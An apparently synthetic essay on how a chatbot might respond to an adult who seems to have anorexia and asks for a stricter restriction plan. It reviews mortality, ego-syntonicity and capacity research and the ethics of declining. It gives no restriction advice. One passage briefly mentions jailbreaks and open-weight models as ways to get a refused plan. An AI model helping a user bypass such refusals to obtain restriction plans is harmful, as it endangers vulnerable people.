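# Responding to suspected anorexia when the person values the illness

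## Anorexia nervosa and the ways a chatbot can respond to it

Anorexia nervosa is an eating disorder in which a person restricts food, fears gaining weight and has a distorted sense of their own body. It has a higher death rate than most psychiatric illnesses, yet many people with anorexia do not want to be rid of it. They experience it as an achievement, a protection or a part of who they are, so when they ask for help, they may want help maintaining the illness rather than recovering from it. Doctors, therapists and families have faced such requests for decades, and general-purpose chatbots can now receive them too.

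Suppose an adult writes to a chatbot that restricting food is the one thing she is good at, and asks for a stricter plan. She does not mention an illness, a doctor or her weight. Her request would look routine without the reason she gives, but people with anorexia often give the same one. Bryant, Aouad and colleagues (2022), in *‘In an otherwise limitless world, I was sure of my limit.’*, brought together 53 interview and letter-writing studies covering 1,557 people with anorexia or a milder form of it, and found achievement or strength as a theme in 22 of the studies. Her reason therefore makes anorexia a real possibility, though it is not enough for a diagnosis.

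When an AI assistant suspects anorexia in a user who does not want to give it up, it could give the help requested, refuse and name a helpline, or decline the harmful part of the request and keep talking. Which it should do depends partly on what the illness does to people and partly on what a chatbot can know about the user.

### The diagnosis and who receives it

*Anorexia Nervosa in U.S. Hispanic/Latino Populations* describes three diagnostic features of anorexia. The person restricts their energy intake. They intensely fear gaining weight, or persistently act in ways that prevent weight gain. They have a disturbed experience of their own weight or shape, or fail to recognise it for what it is. The standard diagnosis also requires a low body weight.

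Someone can meet every other criterion for anorexia without being underweight. *Medical complications and management of atypical anorexia nervosa* (Vo and Golden, 2022) describes the diagnosis for people who have lost a significant amount of weight but whose weight is still in or above the normal range. The word "atypical" makes the condition sound milder than it seems to be. Vo and Golden report medical and psychological complications at least as severe as those of typical anorexia, though they add that good studies are scarce. *Medical instability in typical and atypical adolescent anorexia nervosa* cites an earlier review which concluded that malnutrition after rapid or large weight loss carries similar risks whether or not the person ends up underweight. *Time to revisit the definition of atypical anorexia nervosa* (2024), the introduction to a specialist journal's special issue, reports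 that most of the studies in the issue found few differences between the two conditions. So an ordinary reported weight, or a photograph of an ordinary-looking body, doesn't show that a stricter plan would be safe for the user.

*Anorexia Nervosa in U.S. Hispanic/Latino Populations* gives estimates of lifetime prevalence ranging from 0.1% to 3.6% for women and 0.1% to 0.3% for men. Estimates vary partly because definitions of anorexia differ. *Neuropsychological profile in young girls at high risk of developing anorexia nervosa* gives a lifetime prevalence among females of up to 2% under a strict definition and up to 4% under a broader one. It also gives 15 as the most common age of onset. Researchers have mostly studied White participants and know much less about how the illness presents in everyone else.

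### Danger and recovery

Starvation affects most of the body. *Eating Disorders* (2025), a review in the medical journal JAMA, lists abnormal levels of salts in the blood, a slow heartbeat, disrupted reproductive hormones and loss of bone density among the complications of eating disorders. About half of people with anorexia have depression at some point in their lives. The review found no effective medication for anorexia itself.

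Researchers usually express the risk of death as a standardised mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths in a group of patients divided by the number expected among people of the same age and sex in the general population. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, pooled the studies that reported this ratio and found that people with anorexia died at about five times the expected rate (5.06, 95% confidence interval 3.47 to 7.38). The ratio was similar in men and women. The JAMA review gives an absolute rate of 5.1 deaths for every 1,000 people followed for a year.

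The ratios behind this average vary widely between groups of patients. In one French hospital unit for severe cases the ratio was 15.9. Among all 208 residents of Rochester, in the United States, who came to local health services with anorexia over several decades, it was 0.7, which is no excess. Lai and colleagues found a pooled ratio of 6.11 in studies that recruited from specialist clinics and 2.60 in studies that tried to cover a whole population, but there were only four of the latter and the difference was not statistically significant. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders*, an English study of general practice records, instead made a direct comparison with patients who had no eating disorder and found a death rate about 3.5 times as high. Fivefold is therefore probably a fair figure for people who reach a specialist, and may be too high for the wider group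 that a chatbot would meet. This is uncertain because none of these studies include people who die without a diagnosis.

Lai and colleagues found that suicide accounted for 21% of deaths among people with anorexia (214 of 994), compared with roughly 9% in the general population. They put heart-related deaths at 19%, but that figure is based on only 14 of 77 deaths. A newer meta-analysis, *All-cause and cause-specific mortality risk in individuals with eating disorders* (2026), stresses the risk of suicide early after diagnosis, particularly in anorexia. A reply to the woman in the example that dealt only with food would leave out one of the main causes of death in this illness.

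Most people with anorexia seem to recover eventually. Healio's *Long-term recovery is common in eating disorders* (2016) reports on a study that counted patients as recovered after a full year without symptoms. Of those with anorexia, 31.4% had recovered after nine years and 62.8% after 22. About half of those still ill at nine years had recovered by year 22. *Anorexia nervosa*, a smaller study, found that 64% had fully recovered after 30 years. *Outcomes in people with eating disorders* (Solmi, Monaco and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of all eating disorders and found that recovery rose from 42% in follow-ups shorter than two years to 67% in those of ten years or more. These figures are a reason not to give up on someone who now says she wants to stay ill, but she may spend a decade or more at raised risk before she recovers.

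### How seldom people ask for treatment

According to *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* (Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell, 2017), people with anorexia rarely seek treatment on their own initiative; more often, a worried friend or relative brings them. In the studies the paper cites, 20% to 51% of inpatients and 23% to 73% of outpatients dropped out before treatment ended.

*Screening, assessment and diagnosis in the eating disorders* cites an estimate from a US national survey that only 32% of people with anorexia had ever received treatment for it. For eating disorders in general, the review gives a pooled figure of 23.2% who seek treatment, and adds that many people are more likely to get treatment for weight loss than for an eating problem. The woman who asks a chatbot for a stricter plan is doing something similar, since she asks for help with weight loss and doesn't mention an eating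 problem.

Telling people that they may have an eating disorder leads only some of them to seek help. *Help-seeking attitudes and behaviours among youth with eating disorders* describes a study of 16,396 people whose answers to an online questionnaire showed an eating disorder or a risk of one. About a third said that they would definitely or probably seek help. Two months later, 15.5% had started treatment. Another study in the same review found that only 14% of 405 young people who used social media that promotes eating disorders had ever had treatment, although their symptoms were severe.

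Reluctance is only one reason people with anorexia go without treatment. *You Can Be Simultaneously Powerful and Marginalised at the Same Time* lists shame and denial among the barriers, but also a lack of specialist services and long waiting times. It puts the average delay before specialist treatment for anorexia at two years. Some people who seem to be clinging to the illness may already have asked for help and be waiting for it. A chatbot can't know whether someone is in this position unless it asks.

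### What a clinician has that a chatbot lacks

A doctor who suspects anorexia can examine the patient. *Treatment escalation for people with anorexia nervosa* (Himmerich, Keeler and colleagues, 2024) describes regular monitoring of weight, heart rate, body temperature and muscle strength, along with blood tests for salts, liver and kidney function and white cells, and an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. A bone scan helps to assess long-term damage. Most of these tests measure things that a patient could not report even if she wanted to. A chatbot has only what the user types or uploads, and a person who values her illness has reasons to leave things out.

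The doctor can also take a history and check old records to learn whether the patient has been in hospital before, whether she has attempted suicide and, above all, how her weight has changed. A single weight is a poor guide to the danger, which can depend on how much a person has lost and how quickly, as the atypical cases show. Himmerich and colleagues want clinicians choosing between day care and hospital admission to consider both the rate of loss and whether relatives or other carers can keep the patient safe at home. A chatbot cannot find out either of these for itself, and it cannot admit anyone to hospital.

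A specialist service may begin with weekly therapy, so a therapist who decides to say little about weight in the first session can return to it in the second. Some chatbots keep notes between conversations, but the user can delete them, open a new account or not come back. So anyone designing a chatbot's replies has to assume that any reply could be the last one this person reads.

Himmerich and colleagues recommend more frequent checks during both weight loss and refeeding, when a malnourished person begins to eat more. Even a plan meant to restore health therefore calls for monitoring that a chatbot cannot do. A dietitian in an eating disorder service can check blood results and consult colleagues when writing such a plan.

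One advantage of a chatbot is that it may hear from people no clinician has met. Clinics see only people who come in or are brought by someone else, and the American survey suggests that about two thirds of people with anorexia have never had treatment. Some of those untreated people may confide in a chatbot before telling anyone else.

### Four replies

The chatbot in the example could answer in many ways, but four cover most of the ground.

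Full compliance means that the chatbot supplies the stricter plan. In a common variant, disclaimer compliance, the chatbot first warns about eating disorders. This still counts as full compliance because the woman gets the same plan.

A refusal declines the request and offers nothing else of substance. She reads only a sentence or two saying that the chatbot cannot help with this.

In a helpline redirect, the chatbot gives the person the number of an eating disorder helpline or advises her to see a doctor, perhaps kindly, but does not respond to anything she said about herself.

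In a partial decline, the chatbot withholds the plan, says openly that it is doing so, and continues the conversation. It might ask what being good at restriction gives her, or how the rest of her life is going. It can also give a helpline number, but unlike in a redirect, the conversation does not stop there. Quietly giving her a gentler plan and passing it off as the one she had asked for would not be a partial decline, because the chatbot would be deceiving her.

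Each of the four responses has some merit. Compliance treats her as an adult who may make her own decisions. Refusal at least keeps the chatbot from adding to the harm, and a redirect points her to people who can give help that a chatbot cannot. A partial decline tries to keep her talking without reinforcing the illness, but it leaves a chatbot handling a conversation that a trained therapist would find hard.

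Whichever reply she gets, she can also try other ways to get the plan. She could turn to a pro-anorexia (pro-ana) community, an online group whose members support anorexia or treat it as a way of life. She could use a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give what its developer trained it to refuse. Or she could use an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's supervision. Withholding the plan therefore keeps it only from users who do not get it another way, and the case for withholding it depends in part on how many such users there are.

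## What it means to value the illness

A woman who tells a chatbot that restricting is the one thing she is good at takes pride in something a doctor would call a symptom. Clinicians call such a symptom ego-syntonic, meaning that the person experiences it as fitting her own values and identity. Someone with anorexia may, for example, see her restraint as evidence of a strong character. In contrast, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who washes her hands for hours usually wishes she could stop. Her washing is ego-dystonic, meaning that she experiences it as alien and unwanted.

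Gregertsen and colleagues use the term a little more broadly, to mean that people with anorexia often value it highly. The difference matters because a person can value anorexia as a tool without thinking it is part of who she is. Of the 53 studies that Bryant and colleagues reviewed, 26 reported that anorexia helped people avoid or numb their feelings, and 24 that it felt like a guardian or protector. In 19, participants described it as a role or as bound up with their identity. One of them asked, "if I give up that name what else is there?" Someone who uses anorexia to numb her feelings might accept another way of coping with them, but offering one probably does little for someone who fears she would be nobody without anorexia.

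### Denial, lack of insight, concealment and ambivalence

Valuing anorexia is easy to confuse with several other states, and a person can be in more than one of them at once.

Ego-syntonicity describes how someone regards her symptoms, and is distinct from denial, which means not accepting that she is ill. For *Reluctance to Recover in Anorexia Nervosa* (2011), Nordbø, Espeset and colleagues interviewed 36 Norwegian women who had recently had treatment for anorexia, and 14 described not acknowledging the illness. One had started treatment for what she called a problem with tablets. She felt sorry for the thin patients around her, and realized that she had anorexia herself only after she collapsed.

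Lack of insight, or anosognosia, occurs when an illness makes a person unable to recognise that they have it. Neurologists use the word for patients who cannot move an arm after a stroke and insist that it works. In anorexia, a severely underweight woman might sincerely see nothing wrong, however clearly a doctor explains her test results. In practice it is hard to tell this from denial. Nordbø and colleagues put women who did not want to admit the problem in the same category as women who were unable to.

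Someone who conceals her anorexia knows she has it and misleads other people, for instance by telling her doctor she has recovered. A person who wants to keep the illness has an obvious reason to conceal it, but people also hide anorexia out of shame. Bryant and colleagues found shame as a theme in seven studies.

Ambivalence means wanting both to keep the illness and to be rid of it. A participant in one of the studies that Bryant and colleagues reviewed said, "I don't want to die, but I don't want to recover, though-not yet."

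The woman in the example could be in any of these states, since her message shows only that she takes pride in restricting. She might know she has anorexia and want to keep it, or she might never have thought of her restriction as an illness. She might also have spent the previous evening wishing she could stop.

### What people say anorexia does for them

Much of the research on this subject goes back to *Anorexia nervosa: friend or foe?* (1999), in which Lucy Serpell and colleagues asked 18 patients at an eating disorders unit to write two letters to their anorexia, one addressing it as a friend and the other as an enemy. Three raters, one of them new to the field, independently sorted the statements into themes and largely agreed. Almost all the patients described anorexia as a guardian in their friendly letters, according to a summary in Eating Disorders Review (1999), and about half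 of all the positive statements were about feeling safe and protected. Patients also wrote that anorexia gave them control, or made them special or more attractive.

The researchers read the letters closely, and the patients seemed to fall into two groups. For some, attractiveness was an overwhelming motive. Others never mentioned it, so telling them that thinness isn't beautiful would rebut a claim they had not made.

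Writing to anorexia as a friend required patients to say something good about it, so the letters are better evidence of which benefits they see than of how strongly they feel them. When another team repeated the exercise with 27 adolescents, the themes were mostly the same, but the adolescents put more weight on feeling looked after and on the attention they received. They also reported more distress than the adults and a stronger sense that the illness had fooled them.

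Interviews, which don't require people to praise anorexia, have produced similar answers. In an earlier study, summarised by Gregertsen and colleagues, the Norwegian team asked 18 women aged 20 to 34 what their anorexia meant to them. Like the letter writers, the women mentioned security, avoidance of difficult feelings, mental strength, confidence and a way of communicating distress. Nine spoke of strength or mastery, and eight of feeling worthy of compliments. Five said that anorexia brought them care from other people, and three that it gave them a new identity. Two connected it with a wish to die, so a helper can't assume that someone who wants to keep her anorexia also wants to live.

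Even people who use pro-anorexia websites can be in conflict about their illness. Gregertsen and colleagues describe a study that recruited 14 participants through such sites to learn about people who wanted to keep their eating disorder. The participants described anorexia as an achievement, a refuge and a way of coping, and one said, "Thinness will fix everything." Anorexia had given them a feeling of control, but they felt that control slipping away as the illness took over their thoughts and behaviour. They could not decide whether it was a tool they used or a disease they needed to get rid of, and one said in a single sentence that she both wanted and did not want to recover.

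### Other reasons for not wanting to recover

The later Norwegian study is particularly useful because Nordbø and colleagues asked 36 women directly what reduced their wish to recover. Each interview lasted one and a half to two hours. The women had been ill for almost nine years on average and in treatment for about five.

Women spoke of appreciating the benefits of anorexia in 27 of the interviews. One called her diagnosis "a sort of net beneath me", which caught her whenever she failed at something else. More of the women, 29, described feeling stuck. They could not imagine a life without anorexia or did not believe they could bring one about. Distress of any origin weakened the wish to recover for 20 women, and weight gain did so for 16. Denial, eating and other people's opinions each came up in 14 interviews. Nordbø and colleagues warn against using these counts to judge how common each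 obstacle is, because the interviewers did not ask everyone the same questions. Even so, a person who says she does not want to recover may mean that she has stopped believing she can.

One interviewee, whom the researchers call Hilda, sounds much like the woman in the example. "I'm not good at anything, except starving myself," she said, explaining why it hurt when other people told her that she had great potential and needed to recover quickly. Their encouragement made recovery look like the start of a series of expectations that she would fail to meet. Listing everything the woman in the example could achieve without anorexia might frighten her in the same way.

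All 36 women said that they had wished to recover at some time. Some had felt the wish only in brief moments, while others had held it steadily for long periods. It could also vanish within an hour. One woman described being determined half an hour before a meal and losing all motivation as she sat down to eat. A user who asks a chatbot for a stricter plan wants one at that moment, but she may have wanted something different earlier the same day.

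### Measuring the benefits and the costs

Letters and interviews cannot establish whether people who value anorexia more are also more ill. In *The development of the P‐CAN*, Serpell, Teasdale and colleagues (2004) turned themes from the letters into a 50-item questionnaire, the Pros and Cons of Anorexia Scale, to measure attitudes in larger groups. They gave it to 233 women. Six groups of items cover benefits, such as feeling safe or special, and four cover drawbacks, such as feeling trapped or guilty.

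Gregertsen and colleagues report that women who more strongly endorsed the benefits of the illness had more severe symptoms, but that severity did not rise with endorsement of its drawbacks. They take this as a reason for therapists to address what patients value about anorexia, and doubt that stressing the harm is enough by itself. The results for individual scales are a little more mixed. According to Hoetzel, von Brachel and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing motivation to change in eating disorders*, four of the six benefit scales rose with severity, and one of the drawback scales, hatred of the illness, fell. Most of the women came from a register of volunteers, so the researchers had no diagnosis for the majority.

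The researchers also measured "severity" narrowly, using questions about things such as the drive to be thin and dissatisfaction with one's body. Someone who strongly wants to be thin will tend to agree that anorexia improves her appearance, so part of the correlation may come from asking about nearly the same thing twice. None of the benefit or cost scales correlated with body mass index (weight relative to height), so how much a person praises her anorexia does not indicate how much physical danger she is in.

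Later studies have not reproduced the contrast between benefits and costs, so the claim that only the benefits rise with severity now looks doubtful. Hoetzel and colleagues list a study of 48 adolescents with anorexia in which several of the benefit scales and the cost scales rose with severity. Han, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the pros and cons*, gave a translated questionnaire to 207 Chinese adults, all with a clinician's diagnosis of anorexia or a closely related disorder. Eating disorder symptoms correlated weakly, and about equally, with the benefits (0.279) and the costs (0.240), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

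Han and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the total score for benefits and the total for costs. If loving and hating the illness were opposite ends of a single scale, people who scored high on benefits would have scored low on costs. A helper who knows that someone values her anorexia therefore still knows almost nothing about how much she suffers from it, and has to ask about each separately.

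People without anorexia tend to misjudge how patients see its benefits and drawbacks. Gregertsen and colleagues described a then-unpublished study in which researchers asked healthy undergraduates to fill in the questionnaire as they imagined someone with anorexia would. The students rated the benefits to appearance and fitness higher than patients had, and the drawbacks lower than adult patients had.

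### What changes when a person considers recovery

Psychologists who study how people give up harmful habits often divide the process into stages. In precontemplation a person is not considering change, in contemplation she is thinking about it, and in action she has begun to change. "Decisional balance" describes how she weighs the behaviour's advantages against its disadvantages during this process.

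Research on smoking, cocaine use, diet and several other behaviours has consistently found that people come to see more disadvantages in what they are doing between precontemplation and contemplation, while their view of the advantages changes little. The advantages come to seem smaller to them later, between contemplation and action.

To test this in anorexia, Cockell, Geller and Linden (2002) built a scale from the answers of 246 women, described in *The development of a decisional balance scale for anorexia nervosa*. It covers the burdens of the illness, its benefits, and "functional avoidance", which means using anorexia to avoid other problems. They then compared patients who did not want to change with patients who were seriously considering it, in a sample that Hoetzel and colleagues give as 80 outpatients. Those considering change saw more burdens and better understood how anorexia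 helped them avoid other problems, but they did not see fewer benefits.

This result fits the usual pattern, although Gregertsen and colleagues read it as a partial departure because the benefits had not declined. In other behaviours, the benefits decline when people start to act, and the comparison covered only people who had not yet reached that stage. A study of 44 inpatients, included in Hoetzel and colleagues' review, did find that patients who were readier to change saw fewer benefits as well as more burdens. Some of those inpatients may already have begun to change, which would explain why the two results differ, though nobody seems to have checked. It would not obviously explain why the readier inpatients also scored lower on avoidance, when the outpatients considering change had scored higher.

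Someone can start to think about recovery while still believing everything good she has ever believed about anorexia. The woman in the example is proud of her ability to restrict. She can notice that she is also losing friends because of it without first being talked out of that pride, and arguing about whether she is really good at restricting probably wouldn't help.

The outpatient study does not show that telling her about the drawbacks of the illness would help. It compared two groups of people at one time and did not test whether hearing about drawbacks moves anyone from one group to the other. In research on smokers, people who were not considering change took in less information about the harm and reacted to it with less emotion. Gregertsen and colleagues infer that health warnings may be futile for people with anorexia who are also not considering change. They distinguish between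 knowing a danger and feeling it. A patient may accept that anorexia kills many people and still be sure that her own case is not serious enough.

In a 2019 bulletin for the National Eating Disorder Information Centre in Canada, Gregertsen and colleagues suggest that therapists base the discussion on the drawbacks of anorexia that the patient lists. If she mentions her health, a therapist can offer information about it, but otherwise pressing the information on her is likely to damage the relationship and make her more resistant. She may see a therapist who opens with the harm and ignores what she gets from anorexia as "the enemy". They also observe that the benefits usually come immediately while the drawbacks often come later, which helps explain how someone can see both clearly and still carry on. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for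 change, uses this ambivalence.

### Where the idea of ego-syntonicity falls short

Anorexia usually fits only some of what a person cares about, although the term "ego-syntonic" suggests that it fits the person as a whole. Gregertsen and colleagues describe interviews with people with anorexia about their personal values. Participants saw the illness as an expression of willpower, discipline, hard work and achievement, but they also said that it stopped them from being close to friends and family, caring for others and having fun. Some found that thinking about the values that anorexia obstructed gave them hope and a motive to change.

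The 18 patients who wrote letters to anorexia as a friend also wrote to it as an enemy. In the second letters, they felt cheated by its false promises and angry at having to battle it constantly. They wrote about losing friends and career prospects, being tired of thinking about food, and wasting their lives. Several who had praised anorexia for keeping emotions away also complained that it stifled their emotional life. Bryant and colleagues found a similar split over identity. Anorexia was part of who people were in 19 studies, and 11 contained the theme of a lost sense of self. A helper who takes "this is who I am" as the person's whole view may miss that part of them disagrees.

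Some of what people value about the illness may also result from starvation. According to the theory behind the Maudsley model, a specialist treatment for adults, starvation intensifies both rigid thinking and the beliefs in favour of anorexia that keep the illness going. In one study that Bryant and colleagues reviewed, participants seemed to suppress their emotions more at lower weights, and the researchers suspected that impaired thinking was responsible. Some of the women Nordbø and colleagues interviewed felt elated when they were extremely undernourished, which may reflect the effects of starvation on the brain more than the women's values. Starvation is unlikely to explain everything, though. One participant in the studies Bryant and colleagues reviewed said that she had pursued her goals obsessively since childhood. To separate the effects of starvation from other influences, researchers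 would need to question the same people while they were starved and again after they had regained weight, which the letter, interview and questionnaire studies described above did not do. Whether helpers should have to follow a wish shaped by starvation is a separate, ethical question.

Specialist Supportive Clinical Management concentrates on getting the patient to eat normally again and does little to explore what anorexia means to her. Researchers designed it as a comparison treatment for a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy, and to their surprise it worked as well as the therapy. This is some evidence that valuing the illness (ego-syntonicity) is not the main obstacle to recovery, but it is not decisive. Gregertsen and colleagues point out that the current form of cognitive behavioural therapy usually leaves discussion of the pros and cons of anorexia until the tenth session or later,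 so the trial may have compared two treatments that both neglected the problem at the start.

The choice of participants may also distort the findings. Patients in clinics have often spent years in therapy, where they may have learned to talk about what anorexia does for them. Nordbø and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they deliberately recruited women who had been ill for a long time, all of whom were young and ethnically Norwegian. People who join pro-anorexia sites probably think better of the illness than most people who have it. Both groups describe similar benefits and conflict, which is reassuring because their biases should differ.

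Most of the evidence also comes from women in wealthy countries, and 31 of the 53 studies in the synthesis by Bryant and colleagues were British. In the Chinese study, the broad division into benefits and costs held up but the ten finer groups did not, and Han and colleagues suggest that these groups may not suit Chinese patients. Researchers know least about people who have neither entered a clinic nor joined a forum.

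## Whether a wish that comes from the illness should be followed

Some would argue that the chatbot should give the woman in the example her stricter plan because others should respect an adult's informed wishes about her own body, and she is informed and reasons well.

The premise about respect is hard to reject, since doctors rely on it whenever they let a patient refuse life-saving treatment. The argument could still fail if the illness has changed what the person wants, because reasoning well may then not be enough to make the wish her own. It could also fail if respecting a wish doesn't require anyone to help carry it out.

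### What a capacity test measures

To find out whether a patient is informed and reasons well, doctors and courts assess her decision-making capacity, meaning her ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (Gough, 2025) sets out the law in England and Wales. To have capacity, the patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use it in reaching a decision, and communicate that decision. If she can do all this, others must normally respect her decision, however unwise it seems. If she can't, someone else decides for her.

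The standard clinical test is an interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). It assesses similar abilities but adds what its designers call appreciation. Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, explains that a patient appreciates the facts if she believes they apply to her. She must also be able to compare the likely outcomes of her options and see how they would affect the things she cares about.

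The capacity test does not depend on whether she cares about the right things. Hawkins calls this principle value neutrality, and it protects patients with unusual values from doctors who don't share them. Under a companion principle, diagnostic neutrality, doctors can't conclude that someone lacks capacity just because she has a particular diagnosis.

Anorexia makes these principles hard to apply. Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006), in *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, gave the MacCAT-T to ten female patients aged 13 to 21, and interviewed them and eight sets of parents. The patients generally did well on the test. According to Hawkins, two clearly lacked appreciation, but the rest seemed to know that they were ill and were simply unwilling to gain weight. Grisso and Appelbaum, two of the test's designers, note in their response, *Appreciating Anorexia* (2006), that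 some patients knew they might die and preferred death to losing their identity or feeling disgusting. In the interviews, patients also described changes in their values and their sense of who they were.

Ten patients, some of them children, can't show how often adults with anorexia would pass a capacity assessment. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* gives figures from a study of 70 adult women who had been ill for almost nine years on average. On the MacCAT-T interview, 43 had full capacity and 25 had diminished capacity. Clinicians' own judgement gave nearly the same split, 46 to 24. The woman in the example could easily be informed and reason well, but roughly a third of the women in that study would not have met the standard, and a chatbot has no way to give her the interview.

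### Values that arise from a disorder

Tan and colleagues suggested that a patient can pass the capacity test even though her decision is compromised by "pathological values", meaning values that arise from a mental disorder and not from the person. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues, 2016) gives the overvaluation of thinness as the main example. This overvaluation is almost by definition part of the disorder and is likely to fade as the disorder does. Someone who ranks thinness above survival because she is ill can reason from that ranking without error and still reach a decision she would reject when well.

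The philosopher Demian Whiting objected that this assumes what it needs to prove. As *Demian Whiting on pathological values* (2009) recounts his argument, saying that a value belongs to the illness and not to the patient doesn't explain why a value caused by illness should undermine her capacity. It only repeats the claim. The patients Tan and colleagues interviewed could understand the treatment, weigh its risks and reach a decision. They weighed the risks differently than they would have when well, but in Whiting's view they were still weighing them.

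Whiting seems right that a value's origin does not settle the matter. People acquire values from their parents, from religion and from advertising, and nobody concludes that they can't make decisions. Gough adds that many people with anorexia decided to lose weight, after some reflection, before they became ill, so the disorder cannot have been the original cause of the desire.

In their reply, *Decision-Making as a Broader Concept*, Tan, Stewart and Hope (2009) argued that experts do not agree on what capacity is, and that Whiting had left open whether pathological values might justify overriding a refusal on some other ground. Grisso and Appelbaum thought the existing test could deal with the problem, because a patient who is extremely thin and believes she is fat fails to appreciate her situation. That works for false beliefs, but a patient can know exactly how thin she is and still want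 to be thinner. As Hermann and colleagues observe, the argument fails to distinguish beliefs from values.

In practice, clinicians could use the idea to dismiss any value they dislike, and one proposal comes close to this. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* suggests adding "psychopathological values" to capacity assessments, so that doctors could treat patients who refuse life-saving treatment as having impaired capacity. Doctors would then not have to choose between respecting a refusal and protecting a life, but only because a patient who refused for fear of gaining weight could never count as capable of refusing.

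Courts may already reason this way. Gough cites Boyle's argument that there is no recorded legal case in which a person with anorexia was found to have capacity when refusing treatment. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes the same criticism, that assessors presume incapacity from the anorexia and do not engage with the person's reasoning. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, a survey of British psychiatrists, 72% agreed that refusing treatment is due to the influence of anorexia and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes. Clinicians who start from that belief would probably find pathological values whenever they looked for them.

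### Whether patients see the illness as their real self

Tan, Hope and their colleagues later interviewed 29 women who were being treated for anorexia in the south of England. The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011) reports that almost all the women brought up identity without being asked about it. Many saw anorexia as separate from their real self. One described "the real me, the logic part of me" as constantly battling the anorexia. Some thought other people could help the real self grow stronger.

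Hermann and colleagues disagreed, pointing out that some of the women experienced anorexia as integral to a single self. It is hard to call someone's values inauthentic if she does not recognise any other self that they could conflict with.

The researchers did not think that having an inauthentic self was the same as lacking capacity, or that it could justify overriding a refusal of treatment on its own. If the inner conflict persisted over time, however, it might point to a lack of capacity and perhaps be enough to justify treatment. Otherwise, the conflict was still a reason not to simply accept a refusal of help, since a patient may not mention it at the time. The woman in the example might also have a conflict she hasn't mentioned, and supplying the plan would then strengthen one side of it.

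This does not mean that a helper should tell her which side is really her. Some therapies encourage patients to "externalise" anorexia, or speak of it as something outside themselves, such as an illness voice. The researchers thought this might well help many patients overcome anorexia, but did not know whether people who separate the illness from themselves recover more often. But participants in *Experiences of externalisation in recovery from Anorexia Nervosa* recalled feeling no separation at first, and one theme of the interviews was "It was my voice, it was me". They did not feel understood when others used this language, and they trusted the treatment less as a result.

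*It Was Something Outside of Me, Controlling Me*, another interview study, takes its title from the experience of anorexia as an outside force, but some of its participants had rejected the diagnosis because they felt so closely aligned with anorexia. One said that patients may get treatment for something they honestly do not see as a problem, or "don't wanna get rid of". Telling such a patient that her illness is speaking gives her no way to disagree, because her disagreement counts as further evidence of the illness. A helper can describe the illness as separate from the patient if she describes it that way herself, but has much less reason to impose that description if she doesn't.

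### Anorexia as a passion

The philosopher Louis Charland supported Tan and colleagues in 2006, arguing in *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence* that the test was not a valid measure for some patients because it left out values. He later worked with three of the team on an account that depends less on where a value came from. They proposed that anorexia is a passion, in a sense they took from the French psychologist Théodule Ribot. In *Anorexia Nervosa as a Passion*, Charland defines a passion as a long-term affective syndrome centred on a fixed idea, which directs and organises a person's life in pursuit of a goal. A passion lasts for months or years, while an emotion is simpler and shorter. Western University's *Redefining anorexia may unlock new treatments, therapies* (2014) describes passions as invaluable when they lead to creativity and destructive when they become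 a disorder.

This would help explain why anorexia can feel so much like part of a person's character. Gough describes how a desire to lose weight that begins as one among many can come to dominate the others. It becomes exhausting to resist, and so fixed that even the risk of death does not shift it. It also changes whatever conflicts with it. In extreme cases, when someone has to face the fact that she cannot both live and keep losing weight, she gives up the wish to live. Her desires then agree, but only because one of them has reshaped the rest, which Gough calls "tyrannical coherence".

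Gough proposes that a person decides autonomously only if she can resist the influence of any given feeling, desire or value on her decision. Being unable to resist is different from refusing to. Gough, for example, is a vegan who never expects to eat meat but has no doubt that he could decide to. An assessor using this test would not have to judge whether thinness was worth wanting, which partly answers the worry that clinicians will impose their own values.

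However, Gough takes it as a working assumption that a refusal of treatment by such a patient should not stand, which a defender of her autonomy would dispute. Another philosopher, Jonathan Pugh, leans towards giving the refusal legal weight if her desires and beliefs are coherent. It is also hard to tell in practice whether someone cannot resist a desire or does not want to. A committed athlete and a woman with anorexia might both write that training is all they care about. Charland presents the idea that anorexia is a passion as an empirical hypothesis, and Gough does not claim that his description fits most cases.

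Drawing on interviews with patients, Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013) argue in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* that anxiety can dominate a patient's beliefs, so that she decides on different grounds from the reasons she gives. They also found that conflict between her feelings and the evidence made her preferences unstable. A chatbot may therefore learn little from even a well-argued request about what she will want the next day.

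### Compelling, declining and disagreeing

Most of this debate is about whether doctors may treat a patient who refuses, but nobody is proposing to feed the woman in the example against her will. The chatbot has to decide whether to give her the help she is asking for, and it can be wrong to help someone do something even when it would also be wrong to force her to stop.

Compelling treatment means imposing it on someone who does not want it. Declining to assist means leaving her free to act but taking no part. Expressing disagreement means telling her that she may be making a mistake but leaving the decision to her.

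Compulsion interferes with her body and her liberty, so it needs a strong justification, such as a finding that she lacks capacity or a legal power to detain her. Declining to help doesn't need that kind of justification. A competent patient may refuse an operation, but she can't oblige a surgeon to perform one he believes will harm her. Similarly, a chatbot that withholds the plan takes away nothing she already had. Disagreement needs even less justification, because giving someone reasons treats her as able to weigh them and so doesn't require any doubt about her capacity.

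The argument for compliance therefore fails at its last step, even if she passes every test of capacity and her values are entirely her own. A friend could accept that the decision was hers and still decline to write the plan. A chatbot by itself cannot detain or treat her. It can only decline or disagree, so its developer can decide that it should do so without first settling whether pathological values undermine capacity.

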